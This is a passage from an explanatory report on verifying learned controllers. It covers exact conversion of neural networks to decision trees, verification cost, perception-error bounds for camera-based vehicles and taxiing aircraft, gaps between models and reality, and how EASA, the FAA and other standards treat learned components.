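3. Once every neuron is fixed, the outputs are linear. If different actions can still have the highest score, split the set by comparing their scores.
4. When one action has the highest score throughout the set, make it a leaf.

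For example, suppose a network has one hidden neuron, h = max(0, x), and gives its three actions scores of 0.001, 0 and h. When x is zero or negative, h is 0 and the first action wins. When x is positive, h equals x, so the first action wins up to x = 0.001 and the third wins above that. The equivalent tree has two tests and three leaves.

Skipping neurons that can't change keeps the tree much smaller than one covering every on-off pattern. For fixed numbers of inputs, actions and layers, its size grows at most polynomially with the width of the hidden layers, but the exponent increases with the number of inputs. With two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, the main term of the bound is about 262,000, compared with 2^64, or 1.8 × 10^19, on-off patterns. With four inputs, the main term rises to 1.9 billion. Actual trees can be far smaller, and Chang and colleagues converted each of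 their networks for MountainCar and CartPole in less than a minute. The CartPole trees still grew faster as the networks became larger.

With a step-by-step reachability method, verifying the trees was up to 21 times faster than verifying the original networks on MountainCar over 200 steps. On CartPole, over 25 steps, it was at most twice as fast. The study used its own solver and did not compare it with the leading network verifiers, so the trees' advantage might be smaller with those.

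They also tried encoding an entire MountainCar run as one logical formula. The solver took more than 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours, on runs longer than 38 steps for a network with a single hidden neuron, and on runs longer than 64 steps for the equivalent tree with three leaves. On CartPole, the solver could not reach an answer within that time for any controller of either kind on runs longer than ten steps.

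Since the converted tree always chooses the same action as the network, both earn the same return and the verifiability tax is zero. A proof about the tree also covers the network, apart from rounding differences, so engineers can verify the tree and keep using the network. This avoids the gap left when Farooq and Iqbal verified approximate imitations of their drone networks.

Exact conversion also weakens the case for a rule based only on the type of model. A developer could satisfy a rule requiring decision trees by converting a neural network into one, even if the resulting tree had millions of leaves. The tree would also be oblique, which makes each leaf harder to check. If the rule is meant to make checking practical, it would be better to specify the property to be proved and the computing time allowed for the proof, whichever model the developer chooses.

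### What determines the cost

A rough bound shows why the length of a run often matters more than the size of the tree. Suppose a tree has L leaves and the environment follows a different linear rule in each of E regions. Sadraddini and colleagues point out that the combined system has at most L × E pieces. A run of n steps can therefore follow at most (L × E)^n different sequences of pieces. With 16 leaves and a single rule for the environment, ten steps allow about 10^12 sequences. Halving the leaves reduces this to about 10^9, while halving the steps reduces it to about 10^6.

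The number of state variables affects the computation required differently, because it determines how many boxes a verifier needs to cover a set of states at a given level of detail. This is probably one reason both VESPA and the converted trees did much better on MountainCar than on CartPole. The tasks also differ in their dynamics, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of dimension. Nonlinear motion also adds error at every step, even when the tree always chooses the same action.

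These bounds describe the worst case, and a favourable environment can make a proof much faster. The 31-node tree for simplified Pong has about 16 leaves, which allows up to 10^48 sequences over 40 steps, yet its proof took seconds. The ball moves in straight lines between bounces and keeps returning to the upper half of the screen. Engineers can look for a similar pattern in other systems, such as a vehicle that always returns to a safe following distance. If they find one, they need to prove only that the controller stays safe until the next return. Finding such a pattern may speed up the proof more than removing leaves from the tree.

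## What a proof about the controller leaves out

A proof shows that a controller has a stated property, provided that its inputs are correct and the environment behaves like the model. In operation, a sensor may give the controller incorrect readings, the vehicle may move differently than the model predicts, or the property may not cover the failure that occurs. These gaps affect proofs about both trees and neural networks, but trees have an extra difficulty with sensing.

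### From sensor readings to named variables

A decision tree needs named variables, such as distance, for its tests. A camera supplies thousands of brightness values, and testing whether one pixel is brighter than a threshold gives little information about how far away an obstacle is. Most of the tree policies described so far avoided this problem because researchers took the state, or a list of objects, directly from a simulator.

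The usual solution is to have a neural network estimate the variables and a verifiable policy act on the estimates. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, describe this arrangement with two equations:

y = g(x) + v and u = h(y)

Here x is the true state, g(x) contains the variables the controller needs, v is the perception error, y is the estimate and u is the action. Engineers can prove a property of the controller h for every error up to a stated bound, without analyzing the camera or the perception network. The guarantee holds only while the error stays within that bound.

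The braking tree described earlier brakes whenever the distance is under 12 m, so it provably brakes at every distance from 0 to 10 m. Suppose the speed reading is exact and the distance estimate is always within 0.5 m of the truth. At a true distance of up to 10 m, the estimate is at most 10.5 m, which is still below 12 m. The tree therefore stays in leaf A and brakes, so the proof still holds.

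Now suppose that glare makes the network overestimate the distance by 2 m. The vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and the obstacle is 10 m away, but the tree receives a distance of 12 m. That input belongs to leaf C, so the tree does not brake. The proof is correct, but its condition no longer holds. Engineers could raise the threshold to 12.5 m to tolerate errors of 2 m, but the vehicle would then brake earlier than necessary when the estimate is accurate.

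### Concepts and detected objects

Some researchers train networks to answer yes-or-no questions about an image, such as whether a ball is moving left, and let a policy act on the answers. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) measured how much wrong answers hurt performance. On CartPole, with scores scaled from 0 to 100, policies using three such questions scored at most 77 when the answers were 95 percent accurate and at most 43 when they were 85 percent accurate. In MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds, policies could score 93 with 95 percent accuracy.

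Raman and colleagues also prove that high average accuracy does not guarantee good decisions. If the few errors fall on the worst possible states, the policy can confuse two states that need very different actions.

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, measured the performance lost to perception errors separately from the performance lost by simplifying the policy. For the Atari game Boxing, they trained a network on a list of objects and converted it into a set of if-then rules. With the true objects, the network scored 93.0 and the rules 91.2. When a learned detector supplied the objects, the rules scored 51.8. Converting the network into rules lowered the score by about 2 points, and detection errors lowered it by about 39 more. A network that worked directly from pixels scored 90.3.

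In Pong, the best rules scored less than a point lower with the detector. In a skiing game, the detector often mistook trees for the player, which would give wrong inputs to any policy that relied on it. The scores are averages over only five episodes, but the drop in Boxing is too large to be chance. Comparisons that give decision trees the correct variables can therefore greatly understate how much performance a system that starts from a camera would lose by using a verifiable controller.

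### Aircraft taxiing

The best-studied example of a camera-based controller steers an aircraft along a runway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) describes a network that estimates a small Cessna's sideways position and heading from images taken by a camera on its wing. A linear formula turns these estimates into a steering angle. The formula belongs to one of the easiest families to verify, so most of the difficulty comes from the camera. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) compared the camera with ideal sensing and found that the camera caused additional failures, particularly near the edges of the runway.

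In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) calculated how much error a similar formula can tolerate. They measured the network's errors on simulated runway images, then assumed the worst error within a chosen bound could occur at every moment. Each calculation took at most 2 seconds. An aircraft starting on the centreline provably stayed on the runway for 20 seconds when the bound covered up to 99.68 percent of the observed errors. When it covered 99.7 percent, the aircraft was no longer safe, but changing the formula's two constants made it safe again.

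About 3 errors in 1,000 therefore fall outside the original proof. A single large error would rarely take the aircraft off the runway, because the calculation allows for bad estimates throughout the run. Poor light can cause a long series of large errors, which is more dangerous.

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025), Watson, Alur and colleagues measured how lighting affected TaxiNet, a perception network for an experimental Boeing taxiing system. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of bright images but only 53.87 percent of dark ones. They put the error rates into a simplified model of the aircraft and computed the probability that the aircraft would stray too far from the centreline within 40 steps. For an aircraft that very probably started on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the worst-case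 probability was 3.0 percent in bright light and 55.1 percent in the dark.

Pooling the bright and dark images gave a result of 30.7 percent, which is far too high for daytime and far too low for night. An error bound therefore has to come with the conditions in which it holds, and somebody has to check that the aircraft operates only in those conditions.

### Putting the camera into the proof

Engineers can also try to prove properties of the whole chain from image to action. This requires a mathematical description of the images the camera could produce in each state, so they train a second network to generate those images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses this approach for a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. It divides distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s into 10,000 cells.

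With grayscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, whereas an earlier method had left 38 percent of the cells undecided. Probably no controller could have avoided most of these failures. By the benchmark's figures, the car can brake at no more than 7.9 m/s², so even full braking could not prevent a crash from about 32 percent of the starting states.

The analysis took 1,043 hours on a powerful graphics processor, for images of only 32 by 32 pixels. It settles every cell, but only for images the generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee connects the generated images to the camera, and the training images came from a driving simulator. The generator used for the complete result scored 0.449 on a scale where 1 means a perfect structural match. They also built a better generator for colour images, which scored 0.823,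 and used it to settle just over 80 percent of the cells in 550 hours.

They then compared three perception networks on the colour images:

| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells proved safe in about 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small attention network | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
| Large attention network | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

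The most accurate network was also the hardest to verify. Requiring a proof that covers every step from image to action could therefore push engineers towards a less accurate perception network.

### Statistical bounds on perception error

Geng and colleagues avoid modelling the camera by estimating a bound on its errors from data. Their method builds on conformal prediction, which in its simplest form takes three steps:

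1. Record many runs, for example 1,500, and note the largest perception error in each.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the 1,426th as the bound. A new run under the same conditions will stay within it with a probability of at least 95 percent.

The engineers then compute every state the system can reach with errors up to that bound. Geng and colleagues tightened the result by using separate bounds for different regions, because perception is worse in some places than in others. They applied this to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar, a laser scanner, to steer around a corner. The calculation took 212 hours and showed, with 95 percent confidence, that the car would stay at least 21 cm from the walls.

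A confidence of 95 percent means that up to one run in 20 may fall outside the guarantee, which is far too many for a passenger vehicle. With n recorded runs, the basic method cannot give a bound that fails less often than about once in n runs, so a target of one failure in a billion runs needs about a billion recorded runs. Even if the proof about the controller is exact, the perception error therefore makes rare failures hard to rule out for the same reason they are hard to rule out by testing.

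### Driving without named variables

Many developers of driverless cars are moving away from separating perception from control. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes "end-to-end" models, which take in sensor data and directly output steering and acceleration. Developers first train such a model to imitate human drivers and then use reinforcement learning to improve it in rare situations. In 2024, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving rules with a single network.

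Such a network may not contain an explicit estimate of distance, so engineers have no obvious place to state an error bound or insert a decision tree. They would have to prove its safety over raw images, and the network is far too large for the methods used for the small braking system.

Waymo uses an intermediate design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a perception network that outputs objects and features of the road, along with embeddings, which are lists of numbers without assigned meanings. A second network generates a trajectory from all of these, and a separate onboard layer checks the trajectory before the car follows it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, says that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial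 interest in that conclusion because some competitors rely on such systems.

The checking layer resembles the run-time monitors described earlier, and it can check trajectories against the named objects. A decision tree could use those objects as inputs but could make little use of the embeddings, so replacing Waymo's trajectory network with a tree would discard information that the company considers useful. Waymo does not say which properties the layer checks or whether anyone has proved that it enforces them. If the layer relies on the detected objects, it could approve a dangerous trajectory when the perception network misses an object.

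### Errors in the model of the environment

A closed-loop proof can also fail because the real system moves differently from the model. Geng and colleagues assume that the racing car's tyres never slip. In their model, the car's speed levels off at 2.4 m/s, and full steering takes it around a circle with a radius of about 1.7 m. This turn requires a sideways force of about 35 percent of the car's weight. If a dusty floor allowed only 25 percent, the tightest circle at that speed would have a radius of about 2.3 m. The car could then run wide by more than half a metre, but the proof leaves only 21 cm between the car and the wall.

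The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, failed because engineers relied on a safety argument that held for Ariane 4 but not for Ariane 5. They had reused Ariane 4's guidance software, which left some number conversions unprotected because they had reasoned that the values could not grow too large on an Ariane 4 flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, so one of the values overflowed and the guidance system shut down. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The software was not a learned controller, but a proof about a learned controller can become invalid in the same way when engineers move the controller to a new vehicle.

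In 2020, Radoslav Ivanov and colleagues reported experiments with learned controllers on a real miniature racing car. Controllers that passed verification tended to drive safely where the surroundings resembled the model used for verification. But the car's lidar sometimes returned faulty readings, which was another difference between the model and reality.

Policies that act on named objects are also vulnerable to changes in the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested such policies on altered Atari games. The policies coped better than pixel-based ones when only a game's appearance changed, but they still had trouble when its mechanics changed.

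Engineers can allow for some of these errors by proving safety for a range of values, such as every level of grip between 25 and 100 percent. The proof still leaves out effects nobody thought to include in the model, such as a loose wheel.

### Who writes the property

A verifier checks only the properties it is given. Marzari and colleagues use the example of a robot that can move forward, left or right, and must never move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead. A robot that always turns left at obstacles satisfies this rule, even if it turns into a wall. The engineer can add a rule about walls, but must also think of people, stairs and glass doors.

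Combinations of hazards add to the work because some are dangerous even when each hazard is manageable alone. Twenty hazards form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Even specialists working on a narrow task cover it unevenly. For example, six of the ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks each apply to only one of the 45 networks.

A closed-loop property such as "never collide" can replace many rules about single decisions, because it covers every way of causing a collision. But it requires a model of everything the vehicle might hit, so engineers who write fewer rules have to model more of the vehicle's surroundings. The property can also miss harmful behaviour that does not end in a collision. For example, the Waymo cars that drove into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026 hit nothing, so they would have satisfied "never collide".

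The two properties in the taxiing benchmark have similar limits. They require the aircraft to stay on the runway and move towards its centre, which is a sensible test of steering but doesn't cover obstacles. An aircraft could satisfy both properties and still hit a truck parked on the centreline.

### Do the gaps outweigh the proof?

Sceptics argue that in open environments these gaps matter more than anything a proof can establish. In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, so they can guarantee behaviour only in an approximate model of it. Dickson also argued that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model well, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Nebot and Berrio Perez similarly argue that the range of possible driving situations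 is effectively unlimited, so engineers cannot write a rule for each one.

The strength of this objection depends on what share of failures a proof could prevent. Suppose that 10 of every 100 crashes come from bad decisions that the proof rules out, and the other 90 from faulty perception, wrong models or hazards that nobody listed. If the provable controller performed worse and caused 12 percent more of the other crashes, the total would rise to about 101, and the restriction would do slightly more harm than good. If the proof ruled out 50 of the 100 crashes, the other crashes would have to double to cancel the proof's benefit.

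The share is probably small for a car in city traffic, where perception and other people's behaviour are hard to model. This is a strong reason not to accept a proof about the controller as sufficient evidence that the whole car is safe. Road tests have an advantage here because they exercise the sensors, vehicle and controller together and can reveal hazards that nobody wrote down. Dickson's objection is weaker for a building's heating or an aircraft following a marked centreline, where engineers can list most of the relevant variables and measure the sensors' accuracy.

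Supporters of verification can reply that a conditional proof still rules out one class of failures. If a car with a verified braking rule hits an obstacle that the rule covers, investigators know the rule was not at fault and can concentrate on the sensors, the brakes and the software that runs the rule. Anyone writing a proof also has to state its assumptions, whereas testers may never have recorded the conditions their results depend on. The Ariane inquiry found that the engineers' assumption about the unprotected values was effectively hidden from outside reviewers, partly because the reason for it did not appear in the source code. If the assumption had appeared as a numerical limit in a formal proof, someone could have compared it with the new rocket's planned trajectory.

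Once an assumption is explicit, engineers can sometimes design the system to keep it true. Lin and colleagues studied a simulated lunar rover whose uncertainty about its position grows by 0.1 m per second in the dark and returns to zero when the rover turns on its headlights. They calculated how long the rover could safely drive in the dark from each state, and had it switch on the lights before that time ran out. Within their model, the rover stays safe and can still drive for long periods in the dark. A car could similarly compare its camera's distance estimate with its radar's and slow down whenever the two differed by more than the proof allows, although this would not help if both sensors had the same error.

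## What regulators require of learned controllers

None of the main documents for aviation, road vehicles or industrial safety restricts learned components to particular model families. Under these documents, a developer must supply evidence before a learned controller may operate, whatever model it uses. European aviation guidance also limits how serious the consequences of a failure may be.

### European aviation guidance

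The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper is guidance rather than law, but EASA can apply it to individual projects through special conditions. Developers must state which model family they chose and justify the choice. They may pick a simpler model that fits the data less closely if it still meets the performance targets. EASA notes that simpler models are usually easier to train and explain.

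EASA sets the limit on severity using aviation's design assurance levels. Level A covers components whose failure could be catastrophic, B hazardous, C major and D minor, while E covers components whose failure has no effect on safety. EASA will at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only at levels C to E. EASA's paper counts decision trees as machine learning, so the limit applies to a three-leaf tree learned from data as well as to a neural network.

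Engineers may be able to get around the limit with a very small decision tree. They could rewrite its leaves as ordinary requirements, justify each threshold with a stopping-distance calculation and program the result as conventional software, which can reach level A. They could not do this with thousands of network weights. EASA reports that some applicants are already moving towards methods based on explicit knowledge instead of learning because of aviation's safety standards.

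Two newer EASA proposals would extend the guidance. In June 2026, the agency released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026). On November 10, 2025, it had published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, whose requirements Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes as technology-independent. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), a second rule proposal was due in 2026. A September 2026 EASA conference paper still described both the third issue and NPA 2025-07 as proposals (EASA, 2026).

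### Learning assurance, step by step

Conventional aviation software starts from written requirements, and engineers trace each piece of code back to one of them. A learned model has no such trail, because its weights or thresholds come from data. EASA's substitute is "learning assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns. In outline, the developer must:

1. Write the requirements and define the operating conditions, including the permitted range of each input and how the ranges depend on each other.
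2. Collect data that cover those conditions, check the labels, and divide the data into independent sets for training, validation and testing.
3. Choose the model family and training method, and set targets for accuracy and robustness.
4. Train the model, compare versions on the validation set and show that the training is reproducible.
5. Test the chosen model on the test set, with noisy sensors, in adverse conditions and on inputs outside its intended range.
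6. Freeze the model, convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not changed its important properties.
7. Repeat the tests on the converted model and then in the complete system.

If a model fails in step 5 and engineers adjust it, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design.

Some of these steps are equally hard for every model family. To check that data cover the operating conditions, EASA suggests dividing the input space into cells and counting the examples in each. With ten intervals per input, five inputs give 100,000 cells and 12 inputs give a trillion, even if the controller is a decision tree.

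### A bound that penalizes size

EASA also asks for a limit on the generalization gap, the difference between a model's error in development and its error in operation. One formula in the concept paper says that, with probability 1 − δ, the gap is less than

√[(d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model family can label in every possible way. The table shows the limit for a million examples and δ = 0.05.

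| VC dimension | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 1,646 | 10.8 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 55 percentage points |

For trees that give yes-or-no answers, d is at least the number of leaves. A family of trees as large as the 1,646-leaf climate controller for Tucson therefore has a limit of at least 10.8 points, too loose to be much use. The limit gets looser as models of any type get larger, so a very large tree can have a looser limit than a small network.

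EASA also allows bounds based on a separate test set, which do not depend on the model's complexity. With a million independent test cases, a standard bound of this kind puts the gap below about 0.12 points for any model. A simple family therefore has a clear advantage on this objective only when test data are scarce. Both methods limit only the average error.

### Frozen models

EASA requires applicants to confirm that the system cannot learn during operation. Developers may still retrain a model on the ground and release a new version. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, each new version of a learned system must go through safety assurance, while learning systems remain a research topic and may need new regulations.

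Freezing suits formal verification, and it suits most of the trees and networks described so far, which engineers train before deployment.

A controller's training method can also be an obstacle, because EASA's 2024 guidance does not yet cover reinforcement learning. The guidance might cover controllers that learned by imitation, such as the ACAS Xu networks or a tree made with VIPER, since both learn from labelled examples. For models that imitate a more complex one, EASA even allows test data that come entirely from a high-fidelity model. If regulators agreed that the guidance covers such controllers, distillation would have a regulatory advantage as well as a technical one.

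### Where formal methods count

EASA gives formal methods two main roles. The first is testing robustness. EASA calls formal methods promising for this but says that current ones seem limited to local evaluations, meaning checks around particular inputs. Developers could use a solver to search for inputs that make the model fail, then add those inputs to the training data. This would not require them to prove that the model is safe.

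The second role is checking step 6, the conversion of the trained model. EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal ones. A successful check would show that the aircraft runs the model that engineers tested, but not that the model makes safe decisions.

Formal methods are therefore one kind of evidence among several. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines yet specify which tools and methods would meet EASA's objectives, so a developer with a complete proof about a controller's individual decisions cannot be sure in advance how much testing the proof will replace.

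EASA's approach comes closest to accepting black boxes on tested performance, with strict control of the data and training. It also allows run-time guards. If developers cannot explain a model well enough to meet every objective, they may have to reduce the remaining risk by other means. But EASA does not allow a lower assurance level for individual items within a machine-learning component, which limits how far developers can relax the requirements for a network by adding a guard.

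### What a tree and a network would each have to show

Suppose one company submits the three-leaf braking tree as part of a taxiing aid for pilots, and another submits a neural network for the same function. Both would go through the same seven steps. The table shows where their evidence would probably differ.

| Evidence | Three-leaf tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements, operating conditions and data | Full set | Full set |
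| Choice of model | Show that so simple a model performs well enough | Show that the model does not overfit |
| Coverage of the program by tests | Three tests, one for each leaf | One test can exercise every neuron, so coverage says little |
| Robustness to sensor error | Compare the error with the distance to each threshold | Tests, plus a solver around selected inputs |
| Conversion to the aircraft's computer | Check two thresholds and three actions | Show that rounding and optimization keep outputs within a set tolerance |
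| Explanation for engineers and investigators | The path to the leaf | Additional analysis, such as extracting rules |

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that conventional software tests measure coverage, or how much of a program has run, and that this measure means little for a network because every input uses all the neurons to some degree. The measure still works for a tree because each input follows only one path, so a tree with 1,646 leaves would need at least 1,646 tests.

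Producing evidence for the tree would take less effort, but most of the work on requirements and data would remain. EASA's approach gives developers some incentive to choose a verifiable model family but doesn't require it.

### The FAA's case-by-case approach

According to an FAA (2024) briefing, the agency first released its roadmap in August 2024. The roadmap is a plan rather than a regulation. In it, the agency expects existing rules to be adequate for learned systems. Those rules require equipment to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. The agency also doubts that one type of evidence could suit every application, so it agrees on the evidence with the applicant for each project.

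Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for aerospace companies, describe an early example from Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer. A small neural network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs more computation. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot makes the final decision. It gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how such a network could comply with the rules.

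The FAA puts more weight than EASA on evidence about the finished model. It expects applicants to set requirements for the model's precision, its behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, its expected error, the confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and the completeness of its data. Trees do not always do better than networks on these. The braking tree, for example, is very sensitive to small changes near its thresholds, where a network's continuous output could change more gradually.

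The FAA's approach is also closest to accepting black boxes based on their tested performance. Its roadmap mentions formal methods, but says criteria for choosing suitable ones may still need to be developed.

### The joint SAE and EUROCAE standard

EASA and the FAA hope to rely on a common industry standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, which is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) reported about 1,800 comments from the first ballot and gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European half of the joint committee, now gives December 31, 2026.

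The first version will cover only supervised models that stay fixed in operation, up to level C, and will leave reinforcement learning to a second version. The number of objectives a developer must meet depends on how serious a failure would be. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not agreed on what evidence would be enough at levels A and B.

For air traffic control systems, the draft is slightly more permissive than EASA's 2024 guidance, allowing software one assurance level higher. Like EASA's guidance, it comes closest to accepting a model based on its tested performance after a controlled development process. The FAA is concerned that the draft focuses too much on this process and too little on the model that will be used in flight.

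### Road vehicles, industrial safety and the EU AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification that extends existing road vehicle safety standards to AI. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, gather evidence from data, analysis and tests, and combine it in a structured safety argument. The specification does not prescribe a model family, so it comes closest to accepting a black box on tested performance. A decision tree and a neural network would need the same kind of argument, though the tree's argument could rely more on exact checks.

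ISO/IEC TR 5469, an advisory 2024 technical report on AI in safety functions, comes nearer to distinguishing between models. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the first class. The second needs additional methods, which are available, and the third has no known adequate set of methods. A small tree might belong to the first class and a network to the second, but the class depends on the available methods rather than the model's name, so better verification tools could move a network into a less restrictive class. The report also describes conventional components that supervise an AI component and keep it within safe limits, which makes it the most favourable of these documents to run-time guards.

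The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, event logs, information for users, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for high-risk systems. These requirements are the same for decision trees and neural networks, and they do not include formal proof. The Act is therefore closest to accepting tested performance, with human oversight as an additional safeguard.

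These duties apply to aircraft and cars only indirectly, in that the Act requires EU lawmakers to take them into account when writing rules for those sectors. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. Under the original law, the duties would apply to other high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 for listed uses, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from August 2, 2027 for safety components of regulated products, such as lifts. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed delaying these dates to no later than December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

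### Naming families or setting evidence by severity

A rule that named permitted model families would be simple to enforce. An inspector could recognize a decision tree within minutes, and developers would know before training whether their model qualified. A small authority could apply the rule without experts in neural network verification. Enforcing rules based on evidence takes more expertise, and the FAA has had to hire a chief adviser on machine learning and several certification specialists with AI experience.

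But such a rule could soon go out of date. A list of verifiable families drawn up in 2017 would probably have left out neural networks like those for ACAS Xu, which several tools can now check quickly. Standards take years to change, and the joint aviation committee, formed in 2019, has not yet published its first standard.

Developers could also satisfy the rule without making their controller easier to check. They could convert a network into a huge equivalent tree, or submit a tree with one test and a neural network in each leaf. Regulators could restrict what a leaf may contain and how many leaves a tree may have. But a limit of 100 leaves would exclude the Tucson controller, which is easy to check, and admit the three-leaf tree whose closed-loop proof the solver could not finish.

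The rule would also need a definition of a learned model. The FAA's roadmap describes ACAS X as using risk models developed through machine learning, although the system's table of scores is optimized rather than learned. An engineer interviewed in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* argues that authorities should judge a function by its behaviour and its effect on safety, and that pilots do not care whether it uses a neural network.

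A rule based on the severity of a failure avoids these problems. An authority could accept test results for an advisory function, require exact robustness checks where a failure could injure someone, and require a closed-loop proof or a verified guard where a failure could kill many people. The same network might then qualify for a small drone but not for an airliner. The FAA already makes a similar distinction, suggesting that level D may be appropriate for some small drone systems whose failure could lead to loss of control.

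The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough. Applicants may negotiate for less, and two authorities may reach different answers for the same controller. Nobody has agreed on an answer for levels A and B, so EASA's rule currently works as a ban at those levels, even for a small tree with a complete proof.

Regulators could combine the two approaches by matching the required evidence to the severity of a failure and publishing a list of accepted ways to supply it. For example, checking every leaf of an axis-aligned tree could count as full proof of a property of a single decision. Developers who chose such a tree would know in advance what to submit, while others could offer equivalent evidence for a network. Aviation authorities already accept many industry standards as one means of compliance, but not the only one. Regulators could add new verification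 methods to the list as the methods mature, without rewriting the rule.
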